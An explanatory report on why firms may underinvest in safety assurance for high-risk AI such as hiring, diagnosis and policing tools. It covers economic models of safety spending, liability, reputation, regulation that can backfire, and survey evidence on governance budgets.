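# Underinvestment in safety assurance for high-risk AI, and mandatory audits and other remedies

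## What AI assurance is and who pays for it

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that an AI system is accurate, safe and fair enough for its use. It includes testing, monitoring and audits. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks and communicating the findings to the people who rely on it. This work takes money and staff time and can delay a launch.

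Developers, which build and supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them on people, mostly decide how much to spend on assurance. A deployer may be an employer, a hospital or a police force. Job applicants, patients and suspects have no say in the budget, although much of the harm from a failure falls on them. This is a reason to suspect that developers and deployers spend too little, but it isn't proof, because they also have their own reasons to test. Employers want good recruits, and a supplier whose tool visibly fails will lose customers.

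### A résumé-ranking tool, from developer to applicant

A software company might train a tool on past job applications to read résumés and rank applicants, then sell it to employers. The company is the obvious first tester because it has the model and the training data and can fix the problems it finds. It pays for the tests and can spread the cost over all its customers.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited developers of hiring tools between August 2023 and May 2024, with their consent. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), most of these developers built one model, trained and tested it centrally on information from all their client recruiters, and supplied the same version to every client. One good test can therefore protect applicants at many firms by catching a flaw that could otherwise reach every client.

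The ICO found that developers usually tested accuracy before launch but tended to set their own minimum targets. One had run no planned accuracy test before launch and relied on its tool being "at least better than random", though the tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could change. Many developers checked for bias using the four-fifths rule, which requires the selection rate for any group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If a tool passes 50 in every 100 men, it must pass at least 40 in every 100 women. Several developers guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity, often from names, instead of asking for it, which the ICO considered too inaccurate for monitoring bias effectively. All these developers had agreed to be audited, so the findings may well exclude the least careful firms in the market.

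The employer can ask for the developer's test results before buying, and can then run a pilot. *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), a UK government guide, recommends a pilot because a model can perform differently in a new setting. In the guide's invented example, a ranking tool does 20% worse in the employer's pilot than in the tests the supplier showed before the sale. The supplier suspects the employer's data labelling, the two change it, and performance improves. A developer could not have found that fault alone, because it came from a mismatch between the tool and one customer's records. The guide is less definite about who pays. Under the guide, the supplier sets up the pilot unless the employer has its own experts, which leaves the two to settle the cost in their contract.

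Testing has to continue once the tool is in use, because job requirements and résumés change. According to the same guide, how often to repeat the tests "will depend on your organisation's preferences and capacity", so in practice the employer decides based on its budget.

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers who had volunteered to talk. It concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many were probably letting software take significant decisions about candidates without meaningful human involvement, and that employers needed to tell candidates more about this. A summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) notes that many of these employers had not fully assessed fairness or considered whether their outcomes were biased. Some did review outcomes regularly and made sure the developer had tested for fairness.

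The applicant is last in the chain and has the least information. She sees only a rejection, not her score or anyone else's. She may not know that software ranked her, and according to the recruitment guide, she cannot contest the result if she doesn't know. She could not test the tool even if she were willing to pay. If nobody else tests it either, a qualified applicant can lose the chance of a job, while the employer interviews the next person on the list without noticing the loss and the developer keeps its customer.

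Each of the two firms can also leave responsibility to the other. Some of the developers that the ICO audited had tried to pass all responsibility for data protection compliance to recruiters, usually through vague contracts. Many recruiters are poorly placed to take it on. The trade body techUK observes in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that most organisations buy AI rather than build it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that many lack the capacity or resources to design their own assurance.

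### The main forms of assurance

| Form | What it involves | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Measuring accuracy, errors and differences between groups before release | Developer |
| Local evaluation | Testing the system on the deployer's own data and population | Deployer, often with the developer's help |
| Monitoring after release | Repeating tests and tracking errors while the system is in use | Developer, deployer or both |
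| Impact assessment | Writing an analysis of likely harms and safeguards | Developer or deployer |
| Conformity assessment | Showing, before sale, that a product meets legal requirements | Developer or an approved outside body |
| Third-party audit | Examining the system or its developer against stated criteria | A body that neither built nor uses the system |

A bias audit tests whether results differ between groups such as sexes or races. It can fall under several of these headings because the term doesn't specify who does the testing. In an example from the UK government's introduction, a company brings in an outside auditor to check a system for sifting candidates. The auditor finds that the model favours people who live in a certain area, and an address can be a stand-in for ethnicity or age.

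These forms of assurance provide evidence of different strength. An impact assessment can be done before there is a working system, early enough to change the project, but it only predicts problems. Internal testing measures actual problems, but on data the developer chose. Local evaluation gives a better indication of what will happen to the deployer's own applicants or patients, though a small employer may have too few applicants to detect a difference between groups.

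*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act lets developers of many listed high-risk systems do their own conformity assessments, while assessments in other categories can involve outside bodies. Certain police uses of biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or other physical traits, need independent authorisation. This authorisation covers a particular use, so a system can meet every product requirement and still lack it.

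Kim and colleagues also distinguish audits from assurance. In their usage, an audit mainly examines a system's results, usually after release and to find faults, while assurance also examines how an organisation built and managed the system, and continues throughout the system's life. They treat audits as one major part of assurance.

The argument for outside auditors is that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, argues that the public is right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". But outside auditors may not get the data they need, and the paper acknowledges that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. It also calls for urgent work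 on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) adds that the quality of the services on sale is currently unclear and that clients sometimes withhold information. An outside audit is stronger evidence than a self-assessment only if the auditor is competent, has access to the information it needs and can financially afford to report bad news.

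### Assurance and safety research

Assurance produces evidence about a particular product, such as the results of a bias test on one résumé tool. Safety research produces methods that other people can use, such as a better bias test. The two overlap, and a company may well combine them in its total for "safety spending", but the reasons for spending too little on each are different.

Developers may underinvest in assurance because the harm from a bad product falls on outsiders. They may also underinvest in research because outsiders, including competitors, can benefit from a good method without paying for it. *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source projects that have released data, code and training recipes for improving a common technique in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model on those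 ratings. Any developer can now use these materials. The report also notes that safety can conflict with sales. Strong coding ability is valuable to customers but also useful to attackers, so a developer that limits it makes its product less valuable to customers.

One response to underinvestment is public funding, such as the £11 million fund for new assurance methods in the UK government's roadmap. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and companies to fund research that would make deeper audits technically possible. They treat this as separate from paying for the audits themselves.

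### Hiring, diagnosis and policing

AI is usually called high-risk when its errors can seriously harm a person's livelihood, health, liberty or rights, though some laws define the term more narrowly. AI used for hiring, diagnosis or policing qualifies, but these uses differ in ways that affect who has a reason to pay for testing.

In hiring, the employer buys the tool, but the rejected applicant bears the harm. Errors are nearly invisible because the employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Bias shows up only when someone compares outcomes across many applicants.

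When AI is used for diagnosis, the hospital buys the software, but the patient is harmed if it makes a mistake. A missed disease often comes to light when the patient gets worse, and medical records give doctors some chance of tracing the mistake. Hospitals and clinicians also have a professional duty to the patient that an employer does not have to a job applicant. But a single missed diagnosis can look like ordinary human error, and a hospital may need many cases before it can tell that the software is at fault.

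In policing, the force buys the system with public money and the suspect bears the harm. Someone arrested on a false match may never learn that their name came from software. The force has no customers who can go elsewhere, so any pressure to test the system has to come from courts, regulators, politicians or the press.

### Externalities, hidden quality and liability

An externality is a harm or benefit to someone other than the party whose decision causes it. The lost job in the résumé example is an externality of the decision not to test. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes AI risk as a market failure partly for this reason. When a firm calculates the expected return on an AI investment, it counts its own private return and leaves out harm to others unless it chooses to include it.

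Hidden quality means that buyers cannot see how safe or accurate a product is before buying it, and perhaps not afterwards either. A developer that tests carefully therefore struggles to charge more than one that does not. Published accuracy figures are of limited help. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o model sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic, using eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy against human labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. When Yorke left out every question on which the set-ups disagreed, the default version's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. The study covered only one model and one low-stakes task, but it shows how a seller could truthfully report the higher figure and still give a buyer the wrong impression.

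Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Where it works, it turns an externality back into a cost for the firm, which then has a reason to prevent the harm. It works poorly when victims do not know what happened to them or cannot prove it. Contracts can also move liability between firms without helping the victim. Tomei and colleagues note that, to keep selling, some AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover the customer's losses. Such a promise protects the employer, but the applicant gains nothing from it until she has a successful claim.

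### When low spending is underinvestment

Underinvestment means spending less on assurance than would minimise the total cost of assurance and harm to everyone affected. It exists when a further check would prevent more harm, to anyone, than the check would cost. Formal models are more exact, but invented figures are enough to show the idea.

Suppose an employer could test its résumé tool for £20,000. The test and the correction that follows would save the employer £8,000 in expected losses and save applicants £40,000. The employer declines because the test costs more than the employer would save. This is underinvestment, because the test would have averted £48,000 of harm, and without it the employer, the developer and the applicants are together £28,000 worse off.

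Now suppose that the developer has already tested the tool well on very similar applicants. A second test would save the employer £2,000 and applicants £5,000. The employer again spends nothing, and this time it is right, because the test would cost £20,000 and prevent only £7,000 of harm. The employer's spending on testing is zero in both cases, so that figure alone can't show whether it is underinvesting.

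Low spending therefore proves little by itself. The UK government's roadmap values the country's AI assurance market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and describes independent firms as a relatively small part of it. Those figures do not show whether spending is too low, because they do not show what further testing would have found. High spending does not prove that investment is sufficient either, because an organisation can spend heavily on documents that nobody uses and leave out a cheap test that matters. The fact that harm falls on outsiders explains why a firm might spend too little, but it does not prove that the firm does, because somebody else may insist on thorough testing. techUK reports that investors, insurers and procurement teams are starting to ask for evidence of assurance.

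Better evidence would identify a check that the developer or deployer could have afforded but did not run, or ran and ignored. It would show that the check finds a serious fault, that somebody can fix it, and that the harm averted is worth more than the whole cost, including any delay to a useful system. It should also take into account what would happen without the system. A biased hiring tool may still be less biased than the recruiters it replaces, though this would not excuse leaving a cheap correction undone. Independent tests that find serious faults in systems already in use provide part of this evidence, as do surveys showing that deployers do not test. The most direct evidence would come from following organisations before and after something made them test more, and measuring both the costs and the harms.

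Even with very good data, comparing the costs and benefits of assurance would require putting a price on a wrongful arrest or a discriminatory rejection. Reasonable people disagree about what that price should be, or whether such harms should have one at all. Someone who rejects the pricing can still ask whether a system meets a minimum standard of accuracy and fairness. A system could fail to meet that standard even where further assurance would cost more than the harm it averts.

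## Economic models of how much firms spend on safety

Economic models of safety spending assume that money spent on testing prevents harm, but that each further dollar usually prevents less than the one before. A firm stops spending when the next dollar would save it less than a dollar, so it spends too little if other people bear most of the harm. The models differ mainly in what they add to this, such as buyers who cannot judge a product, or a supply chain in which two companies can each leave the safety work to the other.

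### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends x million dollars on assurance for a hiring tool, and the expected harm from the tool's errors is 4/x million dollars, so doubling the spending halves the harm. The developer bears a share s of the harm through lost customers, lawsuits and repairs, and applicants bear the rest. The developer chooses x to minimize its own cost, x + 4s/x. At the minimum, one more dollar of spending reduces the developer's share of the harm by one dollar, so 4s/x² = 1 and x = 2√s.

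| Share of harm the developer bears | Spending ($ million) | Expected harm ($ million) | Total cost to everyone ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 0.40 | 10.00 | 10.40 |

If a developer bears half the harm, total cost is only 6% above the minimum. If it bears a quarter, it spends half as much as it should on safety, and total cost is 25% above the minimum. If it bears 4%, total cost is more than double the minimum. The size of the problem therefore depends on how small the developer's share is, not just on whether an externality exists. These figures come from an invented curve, 4/x, and a real one could be steeper or flatter.

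The developer that bears a quarter of the harm spends $1 million on safety, and its share of the harm brings its total cost to $2 million. Spending $2 million on safety would raise its total cost to $2.5 million but cut the applicants' share of the harm from $3 million to $1.5 million. The applicants could in principle pay the developer the extra $0.5 million and still be better off, but in practice they don't know one another, and many don't know that the tool exists.

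A law could require the developer to spend $2 million on safety. Complying would cost it a net $0.5 million, so it will comply only if it expects to lose more than that by disobeying. If inspectors catch one violator in ten, the fine must exceed $5 million, and if they catch one in a hundred, $50 million. Actual fines, such as those in New York City's bias audit law, can be far smaller. A law can also require too much spending. If it required $4 million, harm would fall to $1 million and the total cost would be $5 million, the same as with no law.

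### Buyers who cannot see quality

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains why buyers may not reward a careful seller. In his used-car example, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car would sell if buyers could tell good cars from bad, but they cannot. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who therefore refuses to pay 1. At a lower price, owners of the better remaining cars also withdraw them, and the average car is again worth less to a buyer than the price. In this extreme case, no cars sell at any price.

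Akerlof's cars have a fixed quality, whereas a developer chooses how well to test its tool. Suppose good testing adds $10,000 to the cost of each licence and is worth $15,000 to an employer. An employer that cannot distinguish tested tools from untested ones will pay the same for both, so a developer that tests well earns $10,000 less on every sale. It will probably stop testing, although both sides would gain if it could prove that it had tested well. Akerlof discussed guarantees, brand names and licensing as ways to deal with the problem. A third-party audit could also help if buyers trust the auditor.

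*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews later models of product safety, in which firms generally fall further below the best level of care when buyers can see less. It also reports that a firm's reputation can partly make up for what buyers cannot see, though less so as competition increases. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but this part of the article summarises other economists' research.

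Better information helps only with qualities that the buyer is willing to pay for. An employer would pay more for a hiring tool that finds better recruits. If a published audit showed that the tool also turns away qualified older applicants, the employer might still buy it if it is happy with its hires and does not expect to be sued. The harm to those applicants would then remain an externality even though the audit had disclosed it.

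### Firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause

Making the developer pay for all the harm may not correct the externality, because a firm cannot lose more than it owns, as Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows.

Suppose a developer that spends x million dollars on safety has a 0.1/x chance of a single failure that causes $40 million of harm, so that expected harm is again 4/x million dollars. The law makes the developer liable for all of it, but the developer owns only $10 million. Its expected loss is therefore 1/x million dollars, the same as if it were liable for only a quarter of the harm, and it spends $1 million on safety when it should spend $2 million.

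The result depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, which the example assumes, a firm pays whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays nothing if it took the care the law required. Suppose that care costs $2 million. A developer with $10 million can then spend $2 million and avoid liability, or spend $1 million and face an expected loss of another $1 million, for the same total. A developer with slightly more money will choose to be careful, although it could pay only about a quarter of the harm. Negligence rules therefore continue to work for poorer firms, as Shavell found, but only if a court can tell how careful a firm was. For an AI tool, that probably requires records of testing.

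Limited assets also weaken fines. The $5 million fine in the earlier example will not deter a start-up with $1 million.

How much this matters for AI is uncertain. Trout cites strong evidence of the effect in environmental liability, but doubts that it is the main distortion among developers of the most advanced models, who include some of the world's richest companies. The effect could matter more for small suppliers of hiring or diagnostic tools. A firm also has its future profits to lose, which may make it more careful than its current assets alone would suggest. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which the effect depends on what is most likely to put the firm out of business. If that is a large accident, the firm may take more care than is efficient. If it is poor sales, as seems more likely for a start-up selling résumé software, the firm cuts safety spending to stay in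 business and takes even less care than its limited assets would predict.

### Research that rivals can copy

Safety research has a different problem, because firms that don't fund it share its benefits. Suppose a better method of testing for bias would cost $3 million to develop and save each of ten developers $1 million. The method would be worth $10 million to the industry, but no single developer will pay $3 million to save $1 million. Each would rather wait for a rival to develop it. An inventor could keep the method secret and sell access, but then fewer firms would use it and outsiders would find it harder to check.

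Competition worsens underinvestment in one respect. The method costs $3 million however many licences a developer sells, so a firm with the whole market would gain $10 million and pay for the research. If ten firms each had a tenth of the market, each would gain only $1 million and none would pay for it. Trout argues that exploratory AI safety research fits this pattern, because ideas and algorithms spread easily and the cost comes at the start. The argument is weaker for small improvements to methods already in use. For example, developers have extensively refined training on human ratings, since it also improves their products.

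As evidence that firms do too little, Trout cites a survey by Grace and colleagues in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said safety research should get more or much more priority. The survey measures researchers' opinions, not what further research would achieve. When the question gave biased decisions, the kind of harm that matters in hiring, as an example of what safety research covers, the share wanting more or much more priority stayed about the same, but fewer people chose "much more".

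Public grants and joint funding address this problem directly. A law requiring audits may not, because a developer can pass an audit with existing methods, but it might help indirectly by giving more companies a reason to buy better methods.

### One developer and several competing deployers

In the examples so far, one firm decides how much to spend. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a supply chain in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing deployers. Tsoy's illustration is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in this order:

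1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using it.
3. Each deployer decides how much further safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and demand sets their prices.

Each company knows what happened in the earlier steps and looks ahead to the later ones, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last step.

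A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the deployer adds and n is the amount the developer used. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 and discounts the developer's data, which is general and so suits the deployer's task less well. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's data points are as useful as 100 of the deployer's own. The term with b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and β determines how fast that cost falls as data is added. The term a covers all other costs. Only the deployers bear the cost of accidents, through penalties and damage to their reputations.

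The deployer adds data until the next data point costs more than it saves. This gives

k* = max(0, K − n^ρ), where K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is the price of a data point, and A measures how much profit a deployer loses when its unit cost rises. K is the deployer's target for the combined safety training. With β = 1, λ = 1 and bA = 4s, the target is 2√s, the same answer as in the worked example. Tsoy's formula is a more general version of the same trade-off.

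The deployer does only as much safety work as it needs to reach its safety target after counting the developer's work. If the target is 100 and the developer's work counts for 60, the deployer adds 40. If the developer's work counts for 80, the deployer adds only 20 and the finished product is no safer. The developer makes the product safer only if its work counts for more than 100, in which case the deployer adds nothing. The developer can have reason to do that much when there are many deployers, because one round of training benefits them all and the developer can charge each of them for it.

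#### Why deployers may spend more than suits the industry

A deployer that prevents accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are only a transfer. Competing deployers therefore do more safety training than would maximise the combined profits of everyone in the supply chain.

The size of the effect depends on how interchangeable the deployers' products are, which Tsoy measures on a scale from 0 to 1. With five deployers, β = 1 and a score of 0.5, Tsoy's formulas put combined safety training 53% above the level that maximises industry profit, as long as the deployers are still adding training of their own. That is about 3% below the level that maximises "market welfare", which also counts customers' gains from buying the product. With a score of 0.8, training is above the welfare-maximising level too,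 by 9%. So even in this model, whether deployers do too much or too little safety training depends on the details of the market.

More competition can lower each deployer's safety target. As the number of deployers grows, each sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents.

#### Why the developer may spend too little

In the basic model, the developer pays nothing for accidents but still has a reason to invest in safety, because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model. However, the developer has already spent the money when bargaining over the fee starts, so each deployer pays it only part of the benefit from the added safety.

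The developer does only a quarter of the safety training that would maximise industry profit if it and the deployers have equal bargaining power, the fee is a flat subscription, ρ is 0.5, and the deployers are still adding training of their own. It does even less if it charges by the amount of text processed. The deployers would gain by jointly paying for more safety training, but they bargain with the developer one at a time.

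In this range, the deployers still reach their safety target when the developer spends little, so the product is no less safe. But reaching it costs more, because each deployer repeats work that the developer could have done once. Low spending by the developer reduces safety only where the deployers have stopped adding anything themselves.

#### Minimum standards, fines and subsidies

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the finished product has no effect if it is below the level deployers already target. A standard above that level raises safety, and the developer does at least as much safety work as before. A very strict standard can make deployers abandon the technology.

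Tsoy also considers an audit that holds only the developer to a minimum level of safety. Such an audit never lowers the safety of the finished product, but a moderate minimum may not raise it, because deployers do less when the developer does more. A moderate minimum can still be worthwhile, since the developer's training benefits everyone. Too strict a minimum could drive the developer out of the market.

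Larger fines for accidents increase b, and deployers respond by raising their target. With β = 1, doubling b raises the target by 41%. The fines also reduce profits, which may slow adoption. Halving the price of safety data through a subsidy has the same effect on the target and leaves profits higher, but the government has to fund the subsidy and choose the right recipient. While deployers are still adding their own training, a subsidy to the developer changes who does the training without making the product safer.

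An appendix looks at who should be liable. If the law moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match and nobody's safety spending changes. Additional liability can raise safety spending, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, so the net effect depends on the share of accidents that training can prevent.

#### What the model leaves out

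Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with accurate audits and fines large enough that everyone obeys. This assumption matters because, in the worked example, a one-in-ten chance of detection multiplies the necessary fine by ten. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes, treats the deployers as identical and assumes that the AI gives none of them enough of an advantage to drive out the others. The investments are in training data rather than tests, though a similar formula could describe testing if each further test finds fewer faults. Finally, Tsoy assumes that deployers can see how safe the developer's model is before they agree a fee. If they could not, Akerlof's problem would return and the developer would lose its reason to invest.

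The most serious omission for hiring, diagnosis and policing is that market welfare, which counts profits and customers' gains from buying, leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to people. Tsoy adds harm to consumers in an appendix, and the same algebra would work for job applicants. Suppose outsiders suffer three dollars of preventable harm for every dollar that falls on deployers. With five deployers and a score of 0.5, as before, the deployers would do only about half the safety training that is best for everyone, even though they do 53% more than is best for the industry.

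However, preventing accidents also makes the product cheaper to supply, so deployers sell more of it, and any harm that training cannot prevent increases with sales. Tsoy finds that if enough of the harm is of this kind, taking it into account can lower the best level of safety training. Limiting the use of such a product would do more good than improving it.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a more worrying conclusion about minimum standards. As in Tsoy's model, a developer makes a general-purpose product and a deployer adapts it. A regulator announces minimum safety levels, and the two companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer raises safety first, then the deployer can raise it further. Revenue increases in proportion to the final safety level. Each company's cost increases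 with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much.

In the simplest version of the model, every constant equals 1 and the developer and deployer split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25, so the product ends at 0.50. If the regulator requires the deployer, but not the developer, to reach 0.49, safety falls to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded that requirement. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.49 or leave the market, so it stops investing, and the deployer provides all the safety itself. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the deployer's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005.

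In the paper's worked example, the companies can agree on a different revenue split once they know the rule. The developer then still invests almost as much as before but takes about 88% of the revenue, and the product again ends at 0.49.

A fall of 0.01 is small, but the effect can be larger. If the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split of the revenue, some minimum reduces safety, unless one company takes all of it.

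Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The costs alone seem to explain it. In Tsoy's model, each data point costs the same but saves less than the last, so the deployer aims for a fixed total and already makes up for anything the developer leaves undone. A minimum below that total therefore has no effect. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each improvement earns the same revenue but costs more than the last, so the deployer adds a fixed amount, 0.25 in the example, whatever the developer has done. Without a minimum standard, a developer that does less work gets a less safe product and less revenue. The standard removes that penalty by forcing the deployer to fill the gap.

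Which model is closer to reality probably depends on how deployers test. An employer that runs the same short pilot whatever the supplier has done adds a fixed amount of testing, so a weak rule aimed at employers could let suppliers do less safety work. A hospital that keeps testing until it is satisfied with the software's error rate aims for a total level of safety, so a weak rule would make no difference to it. In both models, a minimum that applies only to deployers and is below what the market already provides does no good.

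Laufer and colleagues are more optimistic about regulating both companies. If the developer in their example must reach 0.50 and the deployer 1.00, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each would like to invest more if it were sure the other would too, and the law provides that assurance. But this result depends on customers paying more for every improvement in safety. Employers may well not pay more for a tool that is fairer to the people they reject. In that case, the same rule would cost both companies money, and they would have reason to oppose it.

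### Reputation and demanding buyers

Markets can arguably deal with much of this unaided. If a dangerous product harms its own customers and they understand the risk, they will pay less for it, so the seller bears the harm through a lower price. Trout reports that Polinsky and Shavell used this reasoning to argue that market forces can partly or even wholly replace liability for product accidents. Some studies have found that increasing liability had little or no effect on product safety. Trout's AI example is chatbots that invent answers, which annoys customers and slows sales. Any developer that eliminated the problem would have a large advantage, so developers have a strong incentive to work on it.

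Large buyers can also press developers to spend more on safety. A hospital group can refuse to buy without test results, and an employer worried about discrimination claims can demand a bias audit. In the worked example, such buyers increase the developer's share of the harm. The share doesn't have to reach 100%, because total cost was already close to the minimum when the developer bore half.

The argument is much weaker when the injured person is not the customer, and Trout's review finds that liability matters more in those cases. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool, for example, was never going to buy it. Suppose the developer directly bears a quarter of the cost of the harm, and damage to its reputation has to supply the rest of the incentive to prevent it. The developer would have to lose 75 cents in sales per dollar of harm if every failure became public, but $7.50 per dollar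 of harm for each publicized failure if only one in ten did. Wrongful rejections usually leave no trace, so the proportion in hiring could be far lower than one in ten.

Reputation protects patients better in diagnosis, because more of the errors come to light and patients are the hospital's customers in some health systems, which gives the hospital a reason to demand better software. Reputation helps suspects least, because a police force has no customers to lose. The force might prefer a system that produces more matches, including false ones, if officers see it mainly as a source of leads.

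Firms also share a reputation with their rivals. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all, and they set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Trout considers it an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but notes that federal regulators backed it with the power to revoke licences. The accident was also highly visible, whereas a biased résumé tool does its damage through thousands of separate rejections, so there may never be one event that frightens firms into acting together.

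### Races and the shortage of direct evidence

Competing firms also lose out if safety work delays them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes several companies building similar systems, each of which would rather finish first than second and second than third. If one cuts its safety work to go faster, the others can expect to finish lower unless they cut theirs too. The argument assumes that money spent on safety contributes less to speed than money spent elsewhere. This is not always true, because safety work can keep a tool from failing a customer's pilot, which would delay its release.

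The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, repeats the concern that developers who delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. It also says that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Discrimination in hiring fits that description well, although the report is about general-purpose AI.

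These arguments are mostly theoretical. As recently as July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) described direct empirical evidence on AI races as limited. Earlier contest experiments had linked competition to risk-taking, but few involved a repeated technology race.

That paper also provides some evidence from a laboratory experiment. Participants competed in a repeated race in which unsafe choices brought faster progress but also a growing risk to themselves. Their unsafe choices depended more on how the race was going, particularly on falling behind, than on the level of risk or their attitude to it. This supports the idea that competitive pressure can change behaviour even when the danger stays the same. But the participants were risking their own winnings, whereas a developer of hiring tools is mostly risking other people's jobs.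 They also had no customers, regulators or lawyers to answer to, so the experiment cannot show how much a real company would cut from its assurance budget.

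## What company surveys and interviews show about assurance budgets

Companies have no common accounting category for assurance, so most evidence on what they spend comes from surveys of executives and staff. These surveys usually cover "AI governance" or "AI ethics", which include assurance but also policy writing, employee training and legal advice. These categories can also leave out some assurance, because a company may count a data scientist's model testing as product development. A governance budget can therefore be larger or smaller than the assurance budget.

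### How much organisations spend

The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) reports a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024. The IAPP is a membership body for privacy professionals, and its partner in the report, Credo AI, sells AI governance software. Of the respondents, 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance. Some of these organisations may have been doing very little, since only 39% of respondents' organisations had a committee that dealt with AI and only 8% were recruiting an AI governance professional.

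In the survey, 64% of respondents said the AI governance budget was too small for their organisation's obligations and objectives, 18% said it was sufficient, and the rest were unsure. But when respondents chose from a list of difficulties in delivering AI governance, only 32% picked budget constraints, while 49% picked a lack of understanding of the technology and 49% picked a lack of understanding of the organisation's legal duties.

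People tend to think their own department needs more money. ISACA, another professional association, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its 2026 report, and 43% said their privacy budget was underfunded. If 43% is typical, 64% is high, though the two surveys covered different people in different years.

| AI governance budget | Too small | Sufficient | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $100,000 | 64% | 12% | 24% |
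| $100,000 to $999,999 | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| $1 million to $4.9 million | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| More than $5 million | 31% | 62% | 8% |

The last row of these IAPP figures is unreliable. The report's text contradicts its chart by describing the largest budgets as following the same pattern as those just below them. The percentages are also exactly those that 13 respondents would produce. A separate breakdown by number of employees gives identical figures for the largest and smallest budgets, which is almost certainly a mistake. It is safer to conclude only that most respondents with budgets below $5 million thought their budgets were too small. The IAPP ran another survey, of more than 600 people, in 2025, but *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) left team sizes and budgets to later publications.

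The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The AI ethics trust engine* reports a 2025 survey of 915 executives in 18 industries. They put spending on AI ethics at 7.0% of AI spending in 2024 and expected 8.6% in 2025. These figures cover training, tools, staff, outside consultants and research. The institute's definition of AI ethics includes matters such as environmental sustainability, so part of the 7% may be unrelated to testing whether a system works.

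IBM sells AI governance services, and the report presents ethics spending as good business. Over two years, the companies with the largest ethics shares (10% or more of AI spending) credited AI with 30% more operating profit, on average, than those with the smallest (5% or less). But the executives reported the profit figures themselves, and companies that already profit from AI may have more to spend on ethics. The institute thinks the link most likely reflects companies' experience with AI. It also emphasizes that ethics spending in 2024 exceeded an earlier projection of 4.3%, but that projection came from a different survey, so the difference may partly reflect who answered.

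The consultancy BCG surveyed 2,360 executives, mostly at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. According to BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), companies invested about 0.8% of revenue in AI in 2025 and planned to invest 1.7% in 2026. Health care was close to the average in both years. These totals cover technology, data, training and outside partners, with no separate figure for governance.

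Together, the two surveys imply that a company with $1 billion in revenue would have spent about $8 million on AI in 2025, including about $690,000 on AI ethics. A company with $100 million in revenue would have spent about $69,000 on AI ethics, which might not pay for one full-time specialist. These estimates are rough because the surveys used different samples and definitions. They also can't show whether the spending is too low, since a company that uses AI to summarise meetings may need to spend much less than 8.6% of its AI budget on ethics, and one that uses it to rank job applicants may need to spend much more.

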